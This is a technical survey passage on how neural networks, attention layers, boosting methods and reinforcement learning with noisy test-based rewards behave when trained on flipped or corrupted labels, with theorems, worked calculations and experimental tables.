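Under the logistic loss, a flipped example always contributes to the gradient, so the network eventually fits it. The hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y·f(x)}, gives an example a loss weight of 1 while its margin is below 1 and 0 once the margin reaches 1. The ratio between two examples' loss weights can then be infinite, so proofs that depend on bounding it don't apply. George, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, instead count how many updates each neuron receives from clean and flipped examples.

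Without memorisation, the signal margin would settle near 1 for any flip rate below 1/2. While the margin is below 1, every example has the same weight, so the clean majority increases it. Once it exceeds 1, the clean examples stop contributing and the flipped ones reduce it. George and colleagues find similar behaviour in their full analysis, where clean examples oscillate around the point of zero loss late in training.

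Their inputs have length 1 and combine signal and noise in a single vector. A share q of the squared length comes from the signal, so q is close to SNR² when the signal is weak. Each class has n training examples, k of them with flipped labels, and k must be at most a small fraction of n. The table gives their three results, where c and C are constants that may differ from row to row.

| Signal share q | Training labels that the network fits | Clean test error |
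|---|---|---|
| At most c/√(nd) | All | At least 1/8 |
| Between C·√(log(n/δ)/d) and c/n | All | At most exp(−c·d·q²) |
| Between c/n and c/k | Only the clean ones | At most exp(−c·d·q²) |

For small q, 1/√(nd) corresponds to the generalisation threshold and 1/n to the resistance threshold. The ranges in the first two rows are separated by a factor of about √n, and in that gap the theorems don't determine the outcome. The harmful result in the first row holds for any permitted number of flipped labels, even though a classifier that used only the signal direction would make no errors on this data.

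In the third row, the flipped examples finish with a hinge loss of exactly 1, so the network's output on them is zero. For example, a tiger labelled "cat" activates the "tiger" neurons and not the "cat" neurons, because its signal is strong. Each update from this example weakens the tiger neurons' response to it, until none of them responds. With no active neurons, the example stops affecting the weights, and training ends without fitting its label. George and colleagues show that in the second row, where the signal is weaker, every flipped example keeps at least one active neuron that favours its observed label, which the network can use to fit that label.

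The hinge loss can therefore permanently prevent a network from fitting wrong labels, whereas the logistic loss in the convolutional network only delays this. George and colleagues need the upper limit of c/k in the third row to prove that training stops, but they expect that future work could relax it.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, split an input into vectors called tokens, which represent pieces of words or patches of an image, for example. An attention layer gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and combines the tokens using these weights, which add up to 1. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) studies how such a layer learns from data with flipped labels.

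Their network has the output

f(X) = Σ sₜ⟨ν, xₜ⟩,

where xₜ is the t-th token and sₜ its attention weight. The weights come from the softmax function, which makes sₜ proportional to exp(⟨u, xₜ⟩). Gradient descent trains a matrix and a vector whose product is u. The classifier ν stays fixed and already separates the two classes' signals correctly, so training changes only which tokens the network selects.

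The two classes have perpendicular signal vectors of equal length. One relevant token contains the true class's signal at full strength. A confusing token contains a weak copy of the other class's signal, some tokens may contain weak copies of the correct one, and the rest contain only noise. Every token also has Gaussian noise. The network learns the true signal when u is positively aligned with both class signals, so that the relevant token gets most of the attention. If u were negatively aligned with them, the network would ignore the most informative part of the input. To fit a wrong label, the network has to select the confusing token or a noise token that happens to favour that label.

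In this setting, the flipped examples can dominate an update even when they are rare. An example's effect on the attention weight s₁ of its relevant token is proportional to s₁(1 − s₁), which is 0.25 when s₁ = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when s₁ = 0.99. Suppose that 900 clean examples have reached 0.99 while 100 flipped ones (p = 0.1) are still at 0.5. If all their loss weights are equal, the flipped examples have a total influence of 25 and the clean ones about 9. The flipped examples would already outweigh the clean ones once the clean ones passed about 0.97. The direction of an update therefore depends on how quickly each group's attention weights approach 0 or 1, as well as on the flip rate and the SNR.

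Sakamoto and Sato therefore bound these weights from above and below throughout training. When memorised noise dominates, attention to the relevant token rises on clean examples and falls on flipped ones. The product s₁(1 − s₁) shrinks in both cases, but they prove that its values for the two groups stay close enough for the clean majority to determine the direction of u. The flip rate must again be below a small unspecified constant.

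Their theorem has two parts, separated by the resistance threshold:

- **SNR² much larger than 1/n.** At some training step, the network fits all the clean labels and none of the flipped ones, and its clean test error is below δ.
- **SNR² much smaller than 1/n.** At some later step, the network fits every label, and its clean test error is still below δ.

The first part describes a single moment in training, so it does not rule out the network fitting the wrong labels later. The second part does not cover arbitrarily weak signals, because the theorem requires ‖μ‖ to be at least of order σd^(3/8). SNR² is then at least of order d^(−1/4), so it can be below 1/n only if d is much larger than n⁴. Sakamoto and Sato expect harmful overfitting when SNR² is far below d^(−1/2), but they state this in a remark, not in the theorem.

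Benign overfitting also takes a long time to appear here. The network fits the training labels early, but reaching a low test error takes a number of steps proportional to exp(1/(n·SNR²)). This is because attention scores grow only logarithmically once the softmax is nearly saturated, and the signal's share of that growth is proportional to n·SNR². Halving n·SNR² from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exponential factor from about 22,000 to about 500 million. Like the network trained on XOR data, this one can seem to have only memorised its training set for a long time before it generalises.

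Sakamoto and Sato simulated three cases with 20 training examples, eight tokens per example and a 20% flip rate. The noise had σ = 1, and the confusing token had a tenth of the full signal strength.

| d | ‖μ‖ | n·SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | Harmful overfitting |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Benign overfitting |
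| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No overfitting |

In the first case, the network sometimes fitted a wrong label by selecting a token of pure noise. In the second, it selected the confusing token, as the theory predicts. In the third, it selected the relevant token for both clean and flipped examples, and its training accuracy was 0.8, which matches a network that fits only the clean labels. The theorem requires n·SNR² to be far below 1 in the benign case, but the simulation used 4, so it supports the order of the three outcomes more than the exact position of the boundary.

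### Pretrained transformers

Sakamoto and Sato also tested two pretrained transformers, ViT for images and BERT for text. They reset the final attention layer and trained only that layer for 2,000 epochs, with 10% of the labels wrong. Each entry below gives the training loss followed by the test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | 20 examples | 200 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
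| MNIST (digits) | 0.00, 88.5% | 0.01, 90.0% | 0.03, 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.00, 95.9% | 0.07, 95.1% | 0.12, 95.1% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (medical images) | 0.00, 76.2% | 0.00, 78.5% | 0.02, 81.0% |
| BreastMNIST (medical images) | 0.07, 74.1% | 0.14, 77.1% | – |
| AG-news (news topics) | 0.00, 83.6% | 0.00, 82.2% | 0.00, 77.6% |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.00, 80.1% | 0.02, 78.3% | 0.05, 78.5% |

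They could not control the signal-to-noise ratio of real data, so they varied the number of training examples, n, instead. On CIFAR-10 and TREC, the network fitted the training labels more closely as n fell. They interpret this as a move from no overfitting to benign overfitting, but it is a weak test, because small training sets are easier to memorise under almost any theory. The clearest sign of harm is on AG-news, where accuracy fell by six percentage points as n grew from 20 to 1,000, while the training loss stayed at zero.

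Sakamoto and Sato describe BreastMNIST as a case without overfitting, but its training loss suggests that the network memorised some examples. At p = 0.1, a network that treated flipped examples like clean ones would have an average loss of at least about 0.33. The highest loss in the table is 0.14, so even there the network had begun to distinguish flipped examples from clean ones. A flipped example has a loss of at least log 2 if the network has not fitted its wrong label, so the average loss would be at least 0.07 if the network had fitted none of the wrong labels. On MNIST, PneumoniaMNIST, AG-news and TREC, the loss was below 0.07 at every sample size, so the network had fitted at least some of them.

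## When the flipped signal wins

In the two-patch model, the learned signal can reverse when the wrong labels form a majority, either overall or within a class, or when they fall on the examples with the strongest signals. Randomly flipping a minority of the labels does not reverse it.

### A majority of wrong labels

Suppose an engineer merges two collections of tiger and cat photographs without noticing that they use opposite codes for the classes. Every label from the second collection is wrong. If that collection supplies 70% of the examples, the flip rate p is 0.7, and training proceeds exactly as it would with the signal −μ and a flip rate of 0.3. With enough data, the network classifies tigers as cats and cats as tigers.

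Detecting this mistake requires a few trusted labels, because it can't be detected from the training data. If a classifier is wrong on 90% of new examples, there is a 99% chance that it will be wrong on most of a set of five correctly labelled ones. Reversing its predictions then cuts the error from 90% to 10%, so a thoroughly inverted classifier is easier to repair than one that has learned nothing.

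Most of the labels in a small training set can also be wrong by chance. When each label is wrong with probability p = 0.4, more than half are wrong about 13% of the time with 20 examples, 1.7% of the time with 100, and practically never with 1,000.

A chance majority of wrong labels is usually narrow, so the reversed signal is weak. If 11 of 20 labels are wrong, the factor 1 − 2p in the one-step linear classifier becomes −0.1. With d = 40,000 and σ = 1, the clean test error is then about 56% at ‖μ‖ = 8 and 81% at ‖μ‖ = 20. At 56% error, few people would notice that the classifier is inverted rather than just bad.

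### Different flip rates in the two classes

Write τ₊ and τ₋ for the flip rates in classes +1 and −1, called ρ₊ and ρ₋ earlier. As before, a label is evidence for the matching class only if this quantity is positive:

1 − τ₊ − τ₋.

When 1 − τ₊ − τ₋ is zero, the labels carry no information, and when it is negative, the label +1 is evidence for class −1. The one-step linear classifier depends on the same number. When the classes are equally common, half the examples contribute (1 − 2τ₊)μ on average and the other half contribute (1 − 2τ₋)μ, so the average over all examples is (1 − τ₊ − τ₋)μ.

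A ReLU network can respond to μ and −μ separately, so it doesn't have to average the two classes. The table compares the two models when the signal is strong, the classes are balanced, and neither model memorises noise.

| τ₊ | τ₋ | 1 − τ₊ − τ₋ | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Right on both classes | Right on both classes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Right on both classes | Always predicts −1 |
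| 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | Wrong on both classes | Always predicts −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 | Wrong on both classes | Wrong on both classes |

In the two middle rows, the ReLU network has a clean test error of 1/2, but its outputs differ. With logistic loss, the output for each class settles at the log-odds of the label +1. In the second row, this is −0.4 for class +1 and −2.2 for class −1. Both outputs are negative, but class +1 has the higher one, so a lower cutoff would separate the classes perfectly. In the third row, the output is −1.4 for class +1 and −0.8 for class −1, so no cutoff can put class +1 above it and class −1 below it.

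The sign of 1 − τ₊ − τ₋ therefore determines whether the network ranks the classes correctly, while each class's flip rate determines the sign of the network's output on that class. If 1 − τ₊ − τ₋ is positive and the flip rates are known, the right cutoff for the predicted probability of the label +1 is (1 − τ₊ + τ₋)/2. In the second row this is 0.25, halfway between the 0.4 that the network predicts on examples from class +1 and the 0.1 it predicts on examples from class −1.

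Unequal class sizes can reverse a linear classifier that has no intercept, even if the labels are informative. If τ₊ = 0.6, τ₋ = 0.1 and 90% of the examples belong to class +1, the average contribution along μ is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.1, so the classifier learns −μ. Using the difference between the average inputs of the two observed classes avoids this, because the sign of that difference depends only on 1 − τ₊ − τ₋.

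### More than two classes

With many classes, wrong labels can outnumber right ones without misleading the network, as long as they are spread out. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 80% of its labels are wrong, with the errors divided evenly among the other nine classes. Then 20% of tiger photographs are labelled "tiger" and about 9% have each of the other labels. A network that learns these frequencies still predicts "tiger".

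In general, with K classes and evenly spread errors, the true label remains the most common while p is below 1 − 1/K. This limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. (Some papers instead redraw the label from all the classes, including the true one. Redrawing 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset leaves 28% of them correct.)

Suppose that 60% of tigers are labelled "cat", 60% of cats are labelled "tiger", and the other eight classes have no errors. If the classes are equally large, only 12% of all labels are wrong, but the network learns to swap tigers and cats, and its clean test error is 20%. With 80% noise spread evenly across classes, the same kind of network would make no errors. The overall flip rate is therefore a poor predictor of reversal unless one also knows how the wrong labels are distributed across classes.

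Evenly spread noise still makes learning harder, because the true label is only slightly more common than each wrong label, and detecting that difference takes data. If a class has only ten examples and eight have wrong labels, the true label appears twice. There is a more than 99% chance that another label appears at least as often, so a network usually couldn't identify the true label from label frequencies within that class alone. It would need more examples or would have to rely on what the class shares with others.

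### Stronger signals on the flipped examples

A minority of wrong labels can reverse the sign if those examples have stronger signals. Let the signal patch be aŷμ on clean examples and bŷμ on flipped ones, where a and b are positive. The first step of gradient descent from zero then moves a linear classifier along μ in proportion to

(1 − p)a − pb.

The learned signal is reversed if b/a is greater than (1 − p)/p.

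| Flip rate p | How many times stronger the flipped signals must be |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |

Loss weights change after the first step, so one might expect later training to correct the sign. It does not, if the loss is convex. Ignore the noise and let s be the output that the classifier gives in favour of the true class on a signal of strength 1. The average loss is

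L(s) = (1 − p)·ℓ(as) + p·ℓ(−bs),

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the margin. Its slope at s = 0 is ℓ′(0)·[(1 − p)a − pb], and ℓ′(0) is negative for any sensible loss. If the bracket is negative, the slope is positive, so the loss rises as s increases from zero. A convex function lies above its tangents, so L(s) is larger than L(0) for every positive s. The minimum must therefore be at a negative s, where the classifier predicts the wrong class for every example.

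For instance, if p = 0.3, a = 1 and b = 3, the logistic loss is smallest at s ≈ −0.12. The classifier then disagrees with the labels of all the clean examples, which are 70% of its training data, and agrees with the labels of the other 30%. This lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.693 at s = 0 to 0.687, but without noise even a small negative output makes every prediction wrong.

Memorising noise does not restore the sign in the model with perpendicular noise vectors. Repeating the earlier calculation for the smallest-norm classifier gives

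γ = r·[(1 − p)a − pb] / (1 + r·[(1 − p)a² + pb²]),

where r is n·SNR² for a signal of strength 1. The denominator is positive, so γ has the same sign as before, even though this classifier fits every label.

Errors made by people and software may often have the opposite pattern, in which they tend to fall on examples with weak signals, as with the photographs that Islam and colleagues degraded. This pattern favours the true direction, which gradient descent learns at any flip rate below 2/3 when b/a = 0.5. Reversal is more plausible when a prominent feature causes the mistake, as when a labelling program labels every animal with very bold stripes as a cat.

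### How far random flips can go

Random flips fall on strong and weak examples alike, so they cannot create this imbalance except by chance. A short calculation shows what this rules out. Let f be a model trained with logistic loss on unlimited data, with every label flipping independently at the same rate p < 1/2. Replacing f by −f changes the expected loss by

(1 − 2p) × the average of ŷf(x).

If f's average output in favour of the true class were negative, −f would have a lower loss than f. So the best model in a family cannot have a negative average if the family also contains that model's negation. Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so does the two-layer ReLU network, because swapping its positive and negative filters flips the sign of its output.

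The average can still be positive if a few strong examples outweigh many weak ones that the model gets wrong. Long and Servedio (2009; in print 2010) constructed such a case in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. This is the result on convex losses mentioned earlier, which they stated for boosting, a method that combines simple classifiers by a weighted vote. Their construction needs only four examples, all of true class +1, at three points in the plane. The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly. For logistic loss and a 10% flip rate, solving their equations gives the following numbers.

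| Example | Copies | Input | Output of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1 | (1, 0) | 3.0 |
| Puller | 1 | (0.055, 0.275) | 1.0 |
| Penalizer | 2 | (0.055, −0.055) | −0.009 |

The best weights are about (3.0, 3.2), which misclassify both penalizers, so the clean error is 1/2. Without label noise, training would classify all four examples correctly.

The failure comes from the shared first coordinate. A large first weight would give the weak examples comfortable margins, but it would also greatly increase the loss on the flipped copies of the large-margin example. At an output of 3.0, each flipped copy has a loss weight of 0.95 and each clean copy only 0.05. Although only a tenth of the copies are flipped, their combined effect on the gradient is more than twice that of the clean ones. Increasing the second weight raises the puller's output with less added loss,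 but it pushes the penalizers' outputs just below zero.

Long and Servedio also examined two common remedies. Stopping training early does not help, because rotating the data lets a booster reach the bad solution in its first round. Limiting the total size of the voting weights in advance fails on a different dataset, where the error can come as close to 1/2 as desired.

They then tested three boosting algorithms on 100 datasets of 4,000 examples with 21 binary features and 10% wrong labels. A majority vote over the features would have matched every correct label. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. In further experiments on the same kind of data, *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) found the imbalance directly in the loss weights, which were close to one for mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers but small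 for each penalizer.

These classifiers put positive weight on the useful first coordinate, so they have not learned −μ. They err only on the penalizers. An error of 1/2 here means they are reliably right about half the examples and reliably wrong about the rest.

### Replies to Long and Servedio

The failure depends on unequal loss weights, so one remedy is to make them equal. The loss 1 − y·f(x), which van Rooyen and colleagues call the unhinged loss, does this. They also show that strong regularisation, which penalises long weight vectors, has a similar effect on standard losses. It keeps the outputs close to zero, where the loss weights are nearly equal.

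Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, objected that this kind of robustness does not guarantee accuracy. With the unhinged loss, gradient descent from zero always moves along the average of y·x, and that direction may classify poorly even without flips. In their example, half the data has weak signals, and the classifier misclassifies all of that half even when every label is correct. Weighting all examples equally prevents strong flipped examples from gaining influence, but it also prevents weak clean examples from doing so when the classifier gets them wrong.

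A second reply is that the linear model causes the failure. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that if a model can represent any function, random flips at a rate below 1/2 leave the best classifier unchanged under any standard loss, because the true label is still more likely at every point. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) developed this argument in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, using a boosting algorithm that can train linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm fails with a linear model but finds the best classifier with the other two at any flip rate below 1/2. A tree can give each of the three points its own prediction, so the large-margin example no longer affects the penalizers.

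The conference version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), states that the linear model class causes the failure. The earlier version warned against blaming the model alone. That caution seems justified, because the result assumes that training covers every possible input, with the right proportion of wrong labels at each. When every input occurs only once, as in the two-patch model, a tree flexible enough to isolate each example can copy the wrong labels. A flexible model solves the problem of shared weights, but it needs either repeated inputs or some way to keep memorisation harmless.

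Mansour and colleagues also found that some asymmetric losses, which treat mistakes on the two classes differently, can push the error on the four examples past 1/2. With such a loss, an output of zero might correspond to a 90% probability of class +1. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the correct estimate for every example is 80%, which corresponds to a negative output. The classifier then predicts −1 everywhere, although its probabilities are right. This error again comes from the cutoff and cannot happen on this dataset with a symmetric loss such as the logistic loss.

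### What survives when an adversary chooses the flips

An adversary can put wrong labels where the signal is strongest, so no guarantee can depend on the flip rate alone. Frei and colleagues (2021), who study adversarial label noise, therefore limit how strong the signals can be. They train a two-layer leaky ReLU network of any width on a stream of examples, using each example once. OPT is the share of labels that the best linear classifier gets wrong, which is the flip rate if the true classes are linearly separable.

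The error against noisy labels has two proven bounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If every example has a signal strength of at least κ, the error at some step is at most OPT/κ. If signals can be arbitrarily weak but inputs do not cluster too densely near the class boundary, the bound is √OPT. Both bounds require very strong signals to be exponentially rare, so that the adversary cannot find many of them to flip.

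The proof tracks how well the network's weights align with the best linear classifier. Flipped examples reduce this alignment in proportion to their signal strength, much like the term pb in the calculation above. As long as the error is larger than the flipped examples can account for, the alignment grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the length of the weights grows only as the square root of that number. The alignment cannot exceed the length, so this cannot continue for long, and the network must reach a low error.

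The constants limit this guarantee to small flip rates. With a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs, the first bound is at least 40 × OPT, so it can guarantee an error below 1/2 only if fewer than 1.25% of the labels are wrong. The 2022 theorem by Frei and colleagues covers adversarial flips when all the training examples have similar signal strengths, which removes most of the adversary's advantage.

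The 2021 experiments went far beyond the guaranteed range. The inputs came from two clusters centred at −3 and +3 along one axis. The researchers flipped every label within a chosen distance of the boundary and a random 10% of the rest. When 25% of all labels were wrong, the network still learned an almost straight boundary in the right place. Its accuracy closely matched that of the best linear classifier until more than 30% of the labels were wrong.

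The position of the flips helps explain this success. Most flipped examples lie near the boundary, so they carry only about 18% of the total signal at OPT = 0.25, and about 29% even at OPT = 0.4. The experiment therefore tests the kind of adversarial noise least likely to reverse the sign. Flipping the labels farthest from the boundary would have been a harder test.

More flexible networks did learn the flips near the boundary. A two-layer network with trainable intercepts, a trainable second layer and suitable starting weights came close to the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels, as did a network with three hidden layers. This is an improvement when the test labels are noisy too, but in part of the input space these networks predict the opposite of the original class. The flexibility that lets a classifier overcome Long and Servedio's random flips also lets it learn systematic ones.

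### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

A similar change of sign occurs when a language model learns from rewards instead of labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates several answers to a task, an automatic checker marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. For programming tasks, the checker is usually a set of tests. A false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests, and a false negative is a correct program that fails them.

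Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this process for GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Their central quantity is

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

which is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. This equals 1 minus the false-negative rate minus the false-positive rate. It has the same form as 1 − τ₊ − τ₋, with correct answers as one class and wrong answers as the other.

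In the simplest version of their model, an answer is either correct or wrong. If q is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes over time as

dq/dt = −η·(J/s)·q²(1 − q)²,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive once the minus sign is set aside, so J alone determines the direction. A checker that accepts 70% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, and wrong answers die out. One that accepts 40% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones has J = −0.1, and wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call this second outcome "anti-learning". At J = 0 the model has no systematic tendency in either direction.

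The balance between correct and wrong answers does not affect the sign, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Taking the difference between class averages similarly removes the effect of class sizes in the linear classifier. But the model must produce some correct answers at the start, because training can only make existing answers more or less common.

When J is positive, the theory predicts that noise slows learning without changing its end point. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker, but their formulas suggest that the delay can become much longer late in training. With a perfect checker, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the training time, but with any fixed rate of false negatives it falls only as 1/t.

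An experiment tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards used to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. This is direct evidence for reversal in a trained language model, although the added errors followed the pattern the theory assumes.

### Checkers that repeat their mistakes

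The errors of real test suites are more regular, because a suite that fails to catch a particular bug accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang tested the effect of such errors in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks from MBPP, a standard collection of short Python problems. One group of models received rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a stricter set of about 105 per task. Each group had five training runs of 400 steps.

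On held-out tasks, the models trained with the stricter tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead of those trained with the original tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both groups improved on the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that were rewarded under the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and judged about 48% to be wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests.

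The experiment tested the prediction for positive J, that an imperfect but informative checker still leads to learning, but did not test anti-learning. About 50% of all programs passed both the original and the stricter tests, and about 82% of the programs that the original tests rewarded also passed the stricter ones. If passing both sets counts as correct, J was roughly 0.8, far above zero, where its sign would change. The runs were too short to confirm that the two groups would eventually reach the same accuracy.

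The prediction can fail even when J starts positive, if the checker keeps making the same error. Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, wrong program A 30% of the time and wrong program B 60% of the time. The checker always accepts the correct program and A, and always rejects B. It accepts a third of the wrong answers, so J is 2/3. Training eliminates B, but the checker gives A and the correct program the same reward. Rad and colleagues show that among equally rewarded answers, GRPO favours the one that was most common at the start. Here that is A, so the model ends up always wrong. J falls from 2/3 to zero during training because A makes up a growing share of the wrong answers.

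Zhang found little sign of this process within 400 steps. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed at around 15%, and the untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. On held-out tasks where the original tests were known to be weak, models trained with the original tests finished 1.6 points behind, but this pattern did not replicate clearly in two other model families. The risk may depend on how often the same errors repeat. Zhang cites 2026 experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which systematic false positives caused outcomes ranging from early plateaus to collapse, and the damage depended more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate.

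## Experiments on networks trained with corrupted labels

Two papers from 2017 shaped modern experiments on wrong labels, and their results seem to conflict. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al.) showed that deep networks can fit labels assigned at random. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al.) found that networks can still learn the true classes when a very large share of the labels is wrong.

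Later work largely reconciled the two findings by looking at when each happens during training. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a four-layer convolutional network on 50,000 MNIST digits after replacing some of the labels with random ones. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted nearly all the labels and its test accuracy had dropped. When they stopped training early, test accuracy stayed high, and the network assigned almost every training image to its true class even with half of the labels randomised.

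Li and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a two-layer network trained on inputs that form tight clusters. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong, and the network still assigns every training input to its true class if gradient descent is stopped at the right step. The one-quarter limit is far above the 0.33% in Kou and colleagues' proof, but the data are also much easier. Inputs in the same cluster are nearly identical, so the wrong labels are outnumbered by correct labels on near-copies of the same input. In the two-patch model, every example has its own large noise vector.

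### Learning first, memorising later

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed this sequence in detail. They used a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every neuron is connected to all the neurons in the next layer, with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons each. They trained it on the 60,000 MNIST training images, after changing a fixed share of the labels in every class to one of the other nine digits, chosen at random. Training lasted 200 epochs in batches of 256 images, with ten runs for each share.

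| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images assigned to their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 | Wrong labels fitted at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 0.957 | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 0.938 | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 0.828 | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

At epoch 5, the network had fitted at most 3% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and the network had fitted half of the wrong labels by about epoch 20. Even at 80% noise, it first learned the true classes, because the wrong labels in each class were spread over the other nine digits, so the true label remained the most common.

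The later overfitting was clearly harmful. The final test accuracies were close to the shares of correct labels (80%, 60%, 40% and 20%). A classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would score about the same. This suggests that the networks gave similar new images the labels they had memorised, which does not happen in the high-dimensional theorems. MNIST images have only 784 pixels, so d is far smaller than n.

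### When every label is wrong

Baygorrea and Gomes also trained the network with every label wrong. Its test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The labels were still informative, because an image of a 7 could have any label except "7". The network learned to avoid the true class, which is the ten-class counterpart of learning the flipped signal. When they instead drew every label at random from all ten digits, so that some were right by chance, accuracy was 10.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, accuracy with every label wrong was 1.6%.

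The same architecture therefore learned the true classes, learned nothing useful about them, or systematically avoided them, depending on the labels it was trained on. The switch from learning the true classes to avoiding them must happen between 80% and 100% wrong labels. In theory, it happens at 90%, where the true label stops being the most common, but the experiment included no rates between 80% and 100%.

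The network came close to reversal much sooner when every wrong label was the next digit, so that some 3s were labelled "4". With 40% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the next digit for about 19% of the training images after one epoch, and whether an image was itself mislabelled made little difference. The figure was 3.6% at 30% noise and 0.9% at 20%. At 40% noise, the true label is only one and a half times as common as the wrong one, and early in training this majority was not yet enough for the network to classify every image correctly.

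### Full batches and the first training steps

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order at the start of training. Their main task was modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs. Two-layer networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones, and the gap was wider when wrong answers were rarer.

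These networks used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, so one epoch is a single update. With batches of 256, the multilayer perceptron made 235 updates per epoch. Liu and Lu argue that full batches favour memorisation because the same wrong labels contribute to every update and push the weights in a consistent direction. In small batches, they say, the wrong labels change from one update to the next, and a change that helps fit those in one batch seldom helps fit those in another. They report no small-batch measurements to test this.

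A calculation for one small gradient descent step supports the argument. The gradients of the right and wrong labels partly oppose each other, but the combined update still lowers the loss on both groups. The reduction per example can be larger for the wrong labels because they form a smaller group.

Batch size can't be the only cause, since the two-layer networks in the theorems also train on full batches, yet they fit the correct labels first when the signal is strong. Modular addition probably differs because its rule is hard to learn. The networks fit the training set long before they get new sums right, so at first they have to memorise both the correct and the incorrect answers.

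Liu and Lu report the same early order on MNIST, but their figures there can be explained without memorisation. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones at epoch 1. If it treated mislabelled images like all the others, it would miss their true class 97.1% of the time, and a wrong label chosen at random from the other nine digits would match its prediction in 97.1%/9, or 10.8%, of cases. At epoch 2, the network matched 46.3% of the right labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, and the same calculation gives 6.0% for the wrong ones. The MNIST network may simply have started below chance on the true classes. This objection doesn't apply to modular addition, where a random wrong answer matches a prediction less than 1% of the time.

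After long training on data with 80% wrong answers, Liu and Lu's networks did poorly on new sums. They had learned the true signal, but memorised answers obscured it in their output. In a network that has learned modular addition, each neuron's weights follow a wave across the numbers from 0 to 112. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, test accuracy became almost perfect.

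The same approach worked less completely in a small transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. The method depends on knowing what form the rule takes. Removing whole neurons without using that knowledge helped much less.

### Wrong labels in the context

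Experiments on artificial data can set the signal strength directly. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) did this for in-context learning, in which a model uses labelled examples in its input to classify a new one without changing its weights. Each task had a new signal direction μ, and the examples were scattered around μ and −μ with σ = 1.

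The model was a simplified transformer that predicts the sign of ⟨m, Wx⟩, where m is the average of y·x over the labelled examples and W is a matrix learned from many earlier tasks. If W is the identity matrix, the model is the one-step linear classifier. With 20 examples in 1,500 dimensions, the generalisation threshold is a signal strength of about 2.9.

In one comparison, 20% of the labels were wrong in both the context and the test examples. At a signal strength of 1.35, test accuracy stayed around 50%. At 8.97, it reached 80%, the highest possible score on such labels, and the model reproduced 99% of the labels in the context. The one-step formula predicts about 53% and 80%, so the experiment fits the theory well on both sides of the threshold.

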